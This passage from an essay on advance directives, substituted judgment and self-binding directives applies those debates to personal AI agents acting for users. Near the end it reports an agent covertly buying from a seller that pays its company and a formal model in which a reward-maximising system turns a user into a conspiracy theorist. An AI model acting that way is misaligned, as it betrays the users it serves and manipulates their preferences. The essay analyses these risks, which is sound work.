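Dresser's 1986 article also offered a more radical argument, based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity. Parfit held that we are connected to our past and future selves to varying degrees, through psychological links such as memories, beliefs and intentions. If dementia destroys nearly all of these links, the woman who wrote the directive may be a different person from the patient. She would then have no more right than a stranger to refuse antibiotics on the patient's behalf.

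The idea that Rupina is a new individual has awkward consequences if taken literally. Her children would not be her children, and she would be living in a dead woman's house. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but admitted that many of his arguments would fail if it didn't.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock replied that a directive might have authority even over a different individual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think this depends on whether the patient is still a person, meaning a being with certain advanced mental capacities. If she is, nobody else may take over her affairs, but otherwise the earlier person has "something like a property right" to decide what happens to her, much as people can decide what happens to their own corpses. This comparison fails for the patients who make the question difficult, because they can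 still enjoy music or be afraid.

Jeff McMahan argues that a person's concern for her own future should weaken as her psychological connection to it weakens. He does not claim that dementia creates a new individual. On his view, Rupina before her illness would have only slight self-interested reason to care about herself with dementia, and her interests before and during dementia would be largely independent.

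McMahan sides with the earlier patient, though the previous point might seem to favor the present one. He thinks the earlier patient's interests matter more because they belong to the longer, rational and more unified part of her life. He also claims that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in continuing to live. That claim is doubtful for someone who enjoys most days and is afraid of dying.

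David DeGrazia suggests that the connection is stronger if the earlier person sees her years with dementia as part of her own life story. Jaworska objects in her encyclopedia entry that rational concern for one's own future can't depend on which story one chooses to tell. She has also disputed McMahan's conclusion, arguing that a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, while the patient's survival is at stake.

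For a patient like Rupina, the case for treatment seems stronger than the case for following her directive. She still values things, she has said that she fears death, and antibiotics would be only a small burden to her. The case for following a directive is stronger when the patient has no present wishes, when she will recover and judge what others did, or when the treatment would be a serious burden.

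### What substituted judgment leaves open

In Rupina's case, the instruction to choose as the patient would have chosen if able could mean two things. If "able" means restored to her old self, she would refuse the antibiotics. If it means keeping her present attachments and fear of death but understanding enough to decide, she would presumably accept them. The answer depends on which traits the surrogate decides to keep.

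The *Quinlan* court told surrogates to imagine the patient briefly "miraculously lucid", aware of her condition and that she would soon return to it. The court did not specify what she would care about while lucid, but this made little difference for Quinlan because she was unconscious.

Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, argues that the instruction is also incomplete because it doesn't specify how competent to imagine the patient, or in what mood and with what beliefs. A surrogate could picture her on the last day she was able to decide, at her most capable, as she typically made decisions, or in an idealized form. These could lead to different answers if she received a devastating diagnosis just before she lost the ability to decide. *Deciding for the Incompetent* distinguishes this kind of imagined choice from following the last values the patient held while competent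 and from following only her current values.

This ambiguity also affects the research on surrogate accuracy, in which surrogates always tried to predict the earlier self's answer. Rupina's daughter could have scored 100% in such an experiment and still not known whether to give her mother antibiotics. A patient preference predictor trained on healthy people's answers or on someone's old emails has the same limitation.

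Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, suggest asking which option best promotes the life that the patient valued for herself. This improves on predicting what the patient would have chosen. A man who always misjudged probabilities would probably have misjudged the risks of a treatment too, but his surrogate has no reason to repeat the mistake. However, they expressly set aside patients who object to what their surrogates choose, so they don't say what to do when the life a patient used to value conflicts with the one she now enjoys.

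The philosopher Daniel Brudney argues that the patient's hypothetical choice matters more in some cases than in others. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) describes his four tests: whether the patient's values lasted over time, whether they fit together, how far she had reflected on and affirmed them, and how committed she was to them. A lifelong, devout Jehovah's Witness does well on all four, so Brudney would give her predicted refusal of blood more weight than that of a recent convert who isn't very devout and has belonged to several other faiths.

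This could help in some conflicts over dementia, since a horror of dementia held for decades would count for more than a brief worry after visiting a nursing home. But the tests measure only the strength of the earlier wish, and a surrogate would still need to weigh it against the present one.

Broström and Johansson (2007), like Annoni, doubt that following a hypothetical choice respects autonomy. In *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, they list reasons for respecting people's actual choices, such as that people like deciding for themselves and that children learn to be autonomous by doing so, and argue that these reasons don't apply to hypothetical choices. They don't claim to have refuted the standard, but they think its defenders need to argue that it protects autonomy.

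### Substituted interests

In 2010 the physician Daniel Sulmasy and the lawyer Lois Snyder proposed replacing substituted judgment with "substituted interests." In Medical Ethics Advisor's *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests* (2010), Sulmasy complains that doctors go straight to asking what the patient would have wanted, which nobody can answer very well. Relatives know more about what kind of person the patient is and what she values.

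Under this model, the surrogate tells the doctor about the patient's values and known preferences. They then consider together what her interests are in this situation, and the doctor recommends a treatment. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* explains that the result must not be a prediction of what the patient would have chosen, or simply a report of her preferences. A directive still provides important information, and the patient can use it to state how strictly she wants others to follow it.

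Sharing the decision may also be easier on families. Sulmasy and Snyder report that relatives are less satisfied and more distressed when doctors leave the decision to them without a recommendation. But they acknowledge that their model could bring back medical paternalism, and that researchers would need to study whether the model serves patients better.

Under the model, surrogates should use the patient's "authentic values", and the dispute over Rupina is largely about whether those are her old values or her present ones. The model does have one advantage over substituted judgment, because Rupina's daughter could treat her mother's enjoyment and fear as evidence of her mother's interests without having to claim that Rupina would have consented to antibiotics.

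### How the law settles conflicts

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes a valid and applicable advance refusal of treatment binding on doctors. Under section 25, a refusal becomes invalid if the person withdraws it while she has capacity, later gives someone else legal authority over the same decision, or does anything else clearly inconsistent with the refusal remaining her fixed decision. Even a valid refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she didn't anticipate the present circumstances and that they would have affected her decision.

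The rule about inconsistent conduct resembles an earlier court decision, *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003). A 24-year-old woman, a Jehovah's Witness, had signed a form refusing blood in any circumstances. She later became engaged to a Muslim man, promised to return to Islam, the religion of her birth, and stopped attending Witness meetings. When she became critically ill and could not decide for herself, her father asked the court to allow a transfusion.

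The judge agreed that the refusal was no longer valid. The form stated that she could revoke it only in writing, but he held that this condition had no legal force. He also held that those who wanted to rely on the refusal had the burden of proof, and that any real doubt should be resolved in favor of preserving life. All the evidence concerned things she had done while she was able to decide, so the court had to determine whether she had changed her mind rather than choose between two conflicting wishes.

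It is less clear how section 25 would apply to Rupina. The Act requires a person to have capacity to withdraw a refusal, but doesn't state whether inconsistent conduct also requires it. A judge might count her fear of dying as inconsistent conduct, or might decide that she could act inconsistently with the refusal only if she understood it. If the refusal were no longer binding, her doctors would have to act in her best interests. *Can 'Best Interests' derail the trolley?* explains that they must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, along with the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she had capacity. The Act doesn't rank her past wishes above her present ones.

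Some American laws gave more weight to the patient's present wishes. In 1986 Dresser noted that many states' living-will statutes let people revoke a directive aloud, in writing or by damaging the document, regardless of their mental state. Under such a statute, Rupina could cancel her refusal by tearing up the form, even if she didn't fully understand what it was.

In April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court considered a case about a request to die rather than a refusal of treatment. A 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's had asked in writing for euthanasia, but a later version of her directive said she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. By 2016 she was living in a nursing home and often in distress. She sometimes said she wanted to die, and at other times said it was too soon. Her doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman stirred while the doctor was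 giving her the lethal drug, and her family held her down.

Prosecutors charged the doctor, and a court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019. It held that she did not have to confirm the request with a patient who could no longer form a coherent wish about it. The Supreme Court agreed that a doctor may act on a written request from someone with advanced dementia if the request covers that situation and the doctor meets the other legal requirements.

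The ruling favors the earlier wish, but only within limits. Dutch law also requires the patient to be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the court said that a patient's words or behavior may show that her condition isn't the one she described in her request. A directive alone would not permit a doctor to end the life of someone as content as Rupina.

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires states to respect disabled people's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty advised that, when nobody can determine what a person wants even after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests.

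For the woman with pneumonia, this would be fairly close to substituted judgment. Her daughter would interpret the form, her mother's past remarks and anything her mother could still communicate, but would not have to imagine her mother regaining capacity. Rupina can still express a preference to live, so her caregivers may have nothing to interpret. But if "will" means a person's settled convictions and "preferences" means what the person wants at the moment, Rupina's will and preferences conflict, and the phrase doesn't settle which should prevail. The committee also said that people should decide for themselves when a directive takes effect and when it lapses, so Rupina could have addressed this conflict in her directive.

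### When an able adult changes her mind

None of these positions lets an earlier wish override a competent adult who has changed her mind. Dworkin defends earlier wishes most strongly, but even he holds that when the Jehovah's Witness pleads for blood while competent, the plea is a new exercise of his autonomy, even if it comes from weakness and he will regret it tomorrow. Dresser worries about patients who can no longer update their instructions, but a competent adult can update hers. A competent adult also has the values that matter to Jaworska and the will that matters to Shiffrin.

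The theories of personal identity lead to the same result. Most people who change their minds remain closely connected to their earlier selves. Even if a religious conversion produced a new individual, that individual would still be a person, and Buchanan, Brock and McMahan all deny that an earlier self may control a later person. Substituted judgment doesn't apply, because nobody needs to imagine what an able adult would choose.

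So if the man in Lisbon wakes up and tells his agent to book the overnight connection, his rule from last spring no longer applies to tonight's flight, unless he asked the agent to hold him to it, which raises separate questions. The agent would still need to find out whether he has dropped the rule or is only making an exception.

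## How much freedom people give those who act for them

Rupina wanted others to follow her directive, and the arguments about her assume this. But many people would let a relative or doctor depart from what they wrote. Leeway is the freedom a person gives whoever acts for them to depart from recorded preferences. Doctors can learn how much leeway a patient wants by asking while the patient can still answer.

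### How strictly patients want others to follow their wishes

In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) interviewed 150 dialysis patients about whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the patient's doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if that was in the patient's best interests.

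| Leeway the patient would give | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

No single policy would suit these patients. Always following the directive would be stricter than 61% of them wanted, while overriding it whenever that seemed best for the patient would go against the express wishes of the other 39%. The question assumed that overriding the directive would benefit them, so the 39% wanted it followed even if that was worse for them, much as Dworkin would have followed Rupina's. Patients also disagreed about which factors a surrogate should consider, such as pain, the cost to the family or religious beliefs.

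Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, analyzed responses from patients in five American teaching hospitals who were asked whether, if they lost capacity, they would want their own stated preferences about resuscitation followed or would want their family and doctor to decide. Most preferred to leave it to family and doctor (78% of the 646 seriously ill patients and 71% of the 513 older patients), as Fagerlin and Schneider noted in their case against living wills. Kim and Kjervik (2005), in *Deferred decision making*, reported the same preference in 77% of 362 seriously ill patients in pain, but their data came from the same research program, so this may not be independent confirmation.

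Puchalski and colleagues conclude that most such patients would not want their stated preferences followed, which seems too strong. A patient may leave the decision to her daughter because she expects her daughter to do what she asked. Some of this trust is probably mistaken, since patients tend to overestimate how well their relatives can predict their wishes. The question also offered only two answers, so patients who wanted to give a little leeway had no way to say so.

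Patients who didn't want resuscitation were more likely to leave the decision to others. In the Swiss family study, relatives predicted patients' wishes less accurately in scenarios where most patients refused treatment. People who are more willing to let their relatives decide may therefore have relatives who are more likely to choose wrongly, although the two studies covered different people and decisions.

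### Adding leeway to a record

A form could easily include Sehgal's question. If the woman with pneumonia had answered "complete", her daughter could agree to a few days on the ventilator without first settling what the form meant. "None" would help her less. She would know not to depart from her mother's instruction, but she would still have to work out whether an instruction about prolonging death covers a treatable infection.

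People can also give more leeway on some instructions than on others. Suppose the man in Lisbon had told his agent it could spend up to $500 above the cheapest fare, but that he would never accept an overnight connection. The direct flight costs $400 more, so his instructions would no longer conflict. If the agent also had permission to pay, it could book the flight while he slept.

### Asking others to ignore a later refusal

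Some people want to give those who act for them less freedom. Some write a self-binding directive, which asks others to follow it even if the writer later objects. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in psychiatry, where a patient consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment under conditions she specifies. Writers often call such a directive a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release.

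These directives suit illnesses such as bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression, because capacity comes and goes and people tend to refuse treatment during a crisis. A woman with the disorder might know that when she sleeps three hours a night and starts emptying her savings, she is about to become manic and will insist that she is fine.

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. A patient aged 16 or over writes the directive with her clinician, and an independent doctor checks that she has capacity. She has to describe the circumstances that should trigger compulsory care, the treatment she agrees to, how long it may last and when it must stop. The directive must also state how long it is valid and name a contact person.

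The patient's clinicians can't decide on their own that the trigger has occurred and start treating her. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, explain that a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorize treatment. To change or revoke the directive, the patient must meet the same conditions as when she made it, including capacity, so she can't cancel it simply by objecting during an episode.

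Without a self-binding directive, a Dutch judge can order compulsory care only after finding that the patient has a mental disorder that creates a risk of harm and that such care is a proportionate last resort, according to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*. A self-binding directive lets the patient choose an earlier point for compulsory care to begin. One patient interviewed for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) needed a directive because their episodes never became dangerous enough for doctors to admit them otherwise.

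The safeguards can defeat this purpose. Scholten and colleagues report that authorization can take more than four weeks, by which time an early warning sign may have become a full episode. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) argued that too many detailed rules could undermine the patient empowerment the law was meant to increase. In May 2025 the Dutch government asked the Hoge Raad, the country's Supreme Court, for advice on a draft bill to amend the law. The bill's explanatory memorandum, *Memorie van toelichting*, proposes a shorter court procedure for self-binding directives and temporary compulsory care while the court decides.

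Few other countries have gone this far. German law makes advance refusals binding, even for involuntarily committed patients, but patients can't instruct doctors to treat them against a later objection. England and Wales have no law specifically for such instructions either. Researchers there have proposed that a patient use an advance document to request an assessment when certain symptoms appear. Two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree that she needed admission.

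### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a survey of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. In the survey, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it.

This figure probably overstates support for self-binding among people with bipolar disorder in general. The survey went to about 20,000 people on a British charity's mailing list, and only 5.6% completed it. Respondents first read that some people think self-binding is a good idea. They were then asked about respecting someone's care plan during an episode, even if that person no longer agreed with it. Compulsory treatment wasn't mentioned, so someone could answer yes while imagining a plan that kept them out of the hospital.

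Of the 565 people whose written explanations the researchers analyzed, 463 supported self-binding, and 89% of them said that illness distorts their thinking. Many contrasted the decisions they make when well with those they make when ill, and some described becoming a different person. One respondent, who had given staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

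Being detained doesn't seem to have turned people against self-binding. Among the 193 who reported having been detained, 85% supported it, compared with about 80% of the others. However, people who found detention most traumatic may have been less willing to answer the survey.

### Whether a present refusal deserves respect

The main objection is that a person who refuses treatment now should still be heard, whatever she signed last year. Of the 65 opponents who explained their view, 26 said their thinking when unwell could still be valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Another, who enjoyed being manic and got a lot done in that state, feared that a psychiatrist would press for a directive that covered mania as well as depression.

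Defenders reply that the directive should apply only when the patient has lost capacity. Doctors must then choose between a decision she made carefully and a refusal that her illness may have produced. Unlike Rupina, this patient will probably recover and judge what they did. One supporter in the survey described coming out of episodes grateful to be alive and would have been "mortified" if others had overruled the advance plan. Someone who values mania can decline to sign, or limit the directive to depression.

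This reply is persuasive when the patient has clearly lost capacity, but weaker at the start of an episode, when a self-binding directive is supposed to be most useful. If doctors act on the first warning signs, they may override a patient who can still decide, which Scholten and colleagues consider impermissible. But if they wait until she clearly can't, she may already have lost her savings or her job.

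Gergel and colleagues think this worry is exaggerated, because most respondents described a definite shift from clear to distorted thinking. Only 12 of the 565 were concerned about whether a person would have lost capacity when others acted on the directive. But the respondents were looking back on their episodes, and a doctor has to recognize the shift while it is happening. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed people who had experience with these directives, and they named deciding when to activate one as a risk.

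Some ethicists would avoid the problem by letting doctors follow the directive even if the patient still had capacity. But most of the survey's respondents seemed to assume that losing capacity was the reason for following it, so their support is poor evidence for binding people who can still decide.

### Whether psychiatric directives work

The best trial evidence concerns psychiatric advance directives in general. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* reports a French trial that randomized 394 adults with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar I disorder who had previously been hospitalized involuntarily. Those who received help writing a directive had significantly fewer compulsory admissions than the control group.

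The help came from a peer worker, someone with special training and experience of mental illness. According to the trial's protocol, *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia*, the researchers also invited participants to name a healthcare agent and to share the document with that agent and their psychiatrist. As in Melbourne, the program involved much more than a form, so the conversations may have mattered more than the document.

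Psychiatric directives also have an advantage over most living wills, because the people who write them have usually been through the situation they are writing about. A woman who has had three manic episodes knows which ward she hated and which drug made her worse. One Dutch patient ruled out a particular institution because they knew too many people there.

The French result doesn't show that self-binding directives work. Such a directive asks for compulsory care, so it could succeed by causing an admission that the patient wanted, which would look like a failure if we only counted admissions. But self-binding might also reduce compulsion. Some of the people van Melle and colleagues interviewed thought that reminding a patient of her directive could persuade her to accept treatment voluntarily, and that starting treatment earlier could shorten her stay.

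These interviews covered seven patients, 13 professionals and a policy expert. The researchers found the patients through professionals who worked with the directives, so the sample may leave out people with bad experiences. Few Dutch patients have completed a self-binding directive, and doctors rarely provide compulsory care based on one. There is still no good evidence on whether patients who have a directive do better.

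### Blocking gambling payments

Suppose a woman lost $3,000 on a betting site last month, mostly after midnight. One Sunday afternoon, she tells her AI agent to block gambling payments, even if she later asks it to stop. At 1 a.m. on Thursday, she asks it to allow them again.

She will probably still have capacity, so the agent has no good reason to refuse her forever. But it can reasonably make her wait, because she chose the delay herself on Sunday and a bet is rarely urgent.

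The agent can block any payment to a gambling company, which is much easier to recognize than the start of a manic episode, so it doesn't need to judge her state of mind. She still has to decide whether the block covers lottery tickets, or money sent to a friend who places bets for her. She should decide this on Sunday, because on Thursday she will have a motive to read the rule narrowly.

Her request on Thursday could start a 72-hour waiting period, after which the agent asks her to confirm. If she doesn't reply, the block stays. If she has a strong urge to bet on one evening in ten, and the urges come independently, then after a request made during one urge, there is only about a 10% chance that she will be feeling another when the agent asks her to confirm. Real urges probably cluster, so she may need a longer wait, or a confirmation at midday instead of at night.

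The block ends if she confirms, and it should also expire after a period she chose, perhaps six months, unless she renews it. Changes that make the block stricter can take effect immediately, while changes that loosen it take 72 hours. Dutch law similarly sets demanding conditions for a patient to revoke her directive, but it relies on a capacity assessment, which an agent isn't qualified to make.

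**Appeal.** The agent may also block the wrong payment, such as a deposit for a hotel that has a casino. She shouldn't have to wait three days to correct that. On Sunday, she could name her sister as someone who can approve a single payment, or the company could have a person review the mistake the same day. She should also be able to complain to someone outside her family if a controlling partner made her set up the block.

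The instruction shouldn't exist only in the agent's ordinary memory, where a routine update could drop or reword it. A reworded version might block only "late-night betting", or express only a general wish to save money. The woman might also talk the agent into an exception. Payment software that checks the original rule would avoid both problems. She could still pay the betting site herself with her card, so the block would cover only payments that the agent or her bank controls.

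### Standing permissions

Standing permissions, such as OpenAI's "Always allow" setting, let an agent act repeatedly without asking each time. Users may also give an agent more freedom as they gain confidence in it, as Voorhees did with his Dot. A user who knowingly gives an agent this leeway has no reason to complain when the agent uses it.

But an agent's freedom can also grow without such a choice, because routine use can gradually widen what the agent takes a stored preference to allow. Ding and colleagues' five rules for agents with lasting memory include "scope non-expansion," which means that stored information shouldn't come to authorize more than it originally covered. They also warn that saved login credentials can keep working long after the user meant access to end, and that nothing in a typical language-model agent stops an expired permission from authorizing an action. In the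 work they surveyed, researchers paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to controlling or revoking its use.

A permission should therefore come with its own limits, such as a maximum amount, a purpose and an end date. The agent should check each action against the permission the user originally gave, not against the last action the user allowed. If the man in Lisbon authorizes rebookings up to $150 and then approves one for $200, that approval covers only that flight, and his limit stays at $150 unless he changes it.

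Exceptions to the gambling block need the same treatment. If the woman's sister approves a hotel deposit, the agent should pay the hotel and leave the block unchanged. Otherwise, an agent that learns preferences from behavior might count each exception as evidence that she no longer wants the block, and lift it without the wait she asked for.

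## How users differ from patients who cannot decide

The man in Lisbon is asleep, so his agent can ring him, describe the two flights and ask which he wants, but nobody can get an answer from the woman with pneumonia. Much of the medical research is about people who have to guess what a patient wants because they can't ask, and those findings matter less for a personal AI agent. The findings about how people form and state preferences mostly still apply.

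### Asking instead of guessing

Surrogates' 68% accuracy matters less when an agent can ask the user instead of predicting. But the user's answer may depend on how the agent asks. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people stated different preferences depending on whether they chose between options, rated them or priced them. They conclude that asking about a preference is itself an intervention. The man might refuse to "pay $400 extra" but agree to "avoid a night in the airport". If the agent showed him one flight already selected, it would be setting a default, as the experiment with pre-marked directives did.

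Many users would also rather not answer an agent's questions. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, a forum for investment professionals, summarizes Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had partly replaced approving actions in advance with stepping in when needed. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Programmers can usually test and reverse a change, so travelers may behave differently. But the medical finding about leeway seems to apply to users too, since many people who could make each decision themselves prefer to hand some over.

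### Smaller decisions and more evidence

Most of an agent's actions are much less serious than stopping a ventilator. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. Missouri required clear and convincing evidence of Nancy Cruzan's wishes because nobody could reverse her death, and it would be unreasonable to require the same before buying eggs. Strong evidence still makes sense before an agent does something the user can't undo, such as sending a bitter message to a former partner.

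Small decisions also come up more often. An agent that takes 20 actions a day and gets 95% of them right makes an average of one mistake a day. That accuracy would be excellent for a surrogate, but a user might find such frequent mistakes infuriating.

The agent sees far more of a person's behavior than most relatives do. Few patients had discussed resuscitation with the relatives who predicted their choices, but an agent that has handled 300 dinner orders has plenty of evidence about its user's dinner preferences. However, behavior is better evidence of some preferences than others. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and values. If a woman orders fries at 11 p.m., her agent can infer that she wants them then, but not whether she wishes she would stop. Her daughter may have heard her say she regrets such orders, even if she has seen fewer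 of them.

Agents can also learn from corrections. A daughter deciding for her incapacitated mother may never find out whether she chose as her mother would have, but a user can cancel a booking she would not have made. This makes an agent's predictions easier to test than a patient preference predictor's. Only corrections are strong evidence, though, because a user who keeps the aisle seat her agent picked may like it, not care, or not have noticed.

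### Agency law and the able user

American agency law may be a better model for most users than surrogate law. Surrogate law assumes that the patient can't decide, while agency law was built around people who can, such as a seller who hires an auctioneer. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of agency law, calls the person giving instructions the principal. Under Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, an agent has authority to do what the principal asked for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's instructions and objectives "when the agent determines how to act".

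In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) explains that an agent must interpret instructions in light of what the principal wants when the agent acts, not what she wanted when she gave them. DeMott, the Reporter for the Restatement (Third) of Agency, describes the agent as an extension of the principal rather than a substitute who decides what is best for her.

In the Lisbon case, the agent should therefore work out what the man wants from his fare rule tonight, now that his employer is paying. If it knows that he uses "cheap" to mean anything under $600, it should use that meaning. Otherwise it should read the word as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. This resembles substituted judgment, but the agent doesn't have to imagine the man restored to an earlier state, and he can correct it in the morning.

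Section 2.02 also limits how broadly an agent can interpret an instruction. In Open Casebook's example, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline for the principal but may not sell a house. In a real case, a tax and estate planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form, and the court held that the attorney had no authority to sign it. AI agents will face this problem constantly, because buying almost anything online involves accepting terms. An agent told to book a flight can presumably accept the airline's baggage rules but not give up the user's right to sue over something unrelated.

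Agency law gives less support to the gambling block. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agents must follow the principal's lawful instructions. At 1 a.m. on Thursday, the woman's latest instruction is to allow the payments, so a provider would probably need a separate agreement with her to enforce the 72-hour wait.

### Users who cannot answer

Users closely resemble patients who cannot decide when their agent can't get a reliable answer from them in time. This will happen to many people. Funer and Hempeler cite studies in which about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when they needed a key medical decision. Some patients like these will have agents still paying their bills and answering their messages.

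A missed deadline is the mildest case. The man will be able to decide tomorrow, but the seat may be gone by then. The Utah Code's law on health care decisions has a useful phrase for thinking about how hard the agent should try to reach him. Under that law, being "reasonably available" includes being reachable without undue effort. Three phone calls at 3 a.m. seem reasonable when $400 is at stake, but not when it's only $5.

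An unconscious user can't correct her agent for days or weeks. Under the Restatement, a principal's loss of capacity ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found that the principal lacks capacity. A written document can keep the authority in force after that. A user could therefore write her AI agent the equivalent of an advance directive, saying which tasks should continue, which should stop, and who takes over.

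Dementia may be the hardest case because the user can still answer the agent's questions. Her agent might ask whether she wants a fifth bottle of vitamins this week, and she might cheerfully say yes. Asking no longer protects her, but the agent isn't qualified to judge her capacity, and like Rupina she may have present wishes that deserve respect. The Restatement's rule about notice also works poorly for a slow decline, since years may pass before a doctor or court says she has lost capacity. A sensible arrangement would let her choose in advance a person for the agent to contact if her behavior changes sharply.

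An agent's authority ends once it has notice that the user has died. But software may have no way to find out, so it could go on renewing subscriptions and sending birthday messages. It would be safer for an agent to stop acting and contact somebody when it hasn't heard from the user for a long time.

Intoxication is different again, because the user will recover within hours. If a drunk user tells her agent at 2 a.m. to email her resignation and the agent asks "Are you sure?", she will probably say yes. Few resignations are urgent, so the agent can usually wait and ask at 10 a.m., when she might say no.

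### Naming a chatbot as a health care agent

Some patients may want their AI system to be their surrogate and make medical decisions for them if they lose capacity. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, uses the word "roboagents" for chatbots that people authorize to do this. It considers both a personal AI companion and a chatbot with no training on the patient's values. It discusses tensions over autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and doctors' well-being, and calls for legal clarity.

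Choosing a chatbot is at least a decision by the patient, unlike a prediction made from her old emails. But her choice doesn't make the chatbot's later decisions any more accurate. A chatbot with no information about her values could offer little more than a guess about what most people want.

At least two states probably bar patients from appointing a chatbot as their health care agent. Utah's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, in effect since January 2026, and Delaware's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2025) both define a health care agent as an individual, which ordinarily means a human being. A patient could still ask her human agent to consult a chatbot.

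Naming a human proxy wouldn't help people who have nobody to name. When Sim and colleagues recruited 15 people to train a prototype proxy, six could not identify anyone they trusted with the role. Participants imagined the software as a tool that supports decisions, a proxy that makes them, or an advocate that learns a person's preferences and presents them in discussions about her care. The advocate seems the most practical for someone with no relatives, since a doctor could hear her views without giving software the final say. In Singapore, where the study took place, even a legally appointed human proxy can't bind doctors on resuscitation. Doctors consider the proxy's instructions but must act in the patient's best interests.

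### A provider with something to gain

Surrogates can have conflicts of interest too. A daughter may stand to inherit, or may be exhausted from years of caring for her mother. But the doctors know who she is and can watch for these conflicts, whereas a user may know nothing about her AI provider's business deals.

Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. She gets the item within her limit, so she has no reason to suspect anything. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem and distinguish it from cases where an agent misunderstands its instructions.

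Ambiguous preferences make such a bias even harder to spot. Suppose airlines pay the man's provider a 5% commission, so the direct flight earns it $20 more. Because his instructions conflict, the provider could defend either flight as an honest reading of them, and slightly favoring the more expensive direct flight would look considerate. An auditor would have to compare many similar bookings to detect whether the agent's reading of users' wishes changed with the commission.

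### Influence on the preferences an agent records

An agent talks to its user every day and can influence what she wants, whereas a surrogate cannot influence what an unconscious patient wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard model of an AI system's choices uses one fixed reward function to score each action. In their model, the score also depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

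In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates the idea, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total after H exposures is:

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

This is zero after two exposures and positive from the third onward, so a system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

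Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would cause other problems. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would pull him back whenever he started to lose interest. In another example, borrowed from Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that scored outcomes by that ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him from quitting. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may have to do nothing.

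Two of these objectives resemble the positions in the dispute over Rupina. Judging by original preferences is like following her directive, and judging by current satisfaction is like considering only what she wants now. But an agent that helped to produce a user's present wish has much less right to rely on it than Rupina's doctors have to rely on hers, because they did not cause her dementia.

These examples show what a perfect optimizer would do, not how existing products behave. There is little evidence about real users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some, the model remembered earlier conversations; for others, it knew their answers to a survey; for the rest, it had no personal information. Changes in how close participants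 felt to the AI, and how useful they thought it was, came mostly from repeated use rather than personalization. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Every group used an AI, so it is hard to separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering similar questions every day. Five days is also too short to show whether an agent gradually changes what someone buys or where she travels.

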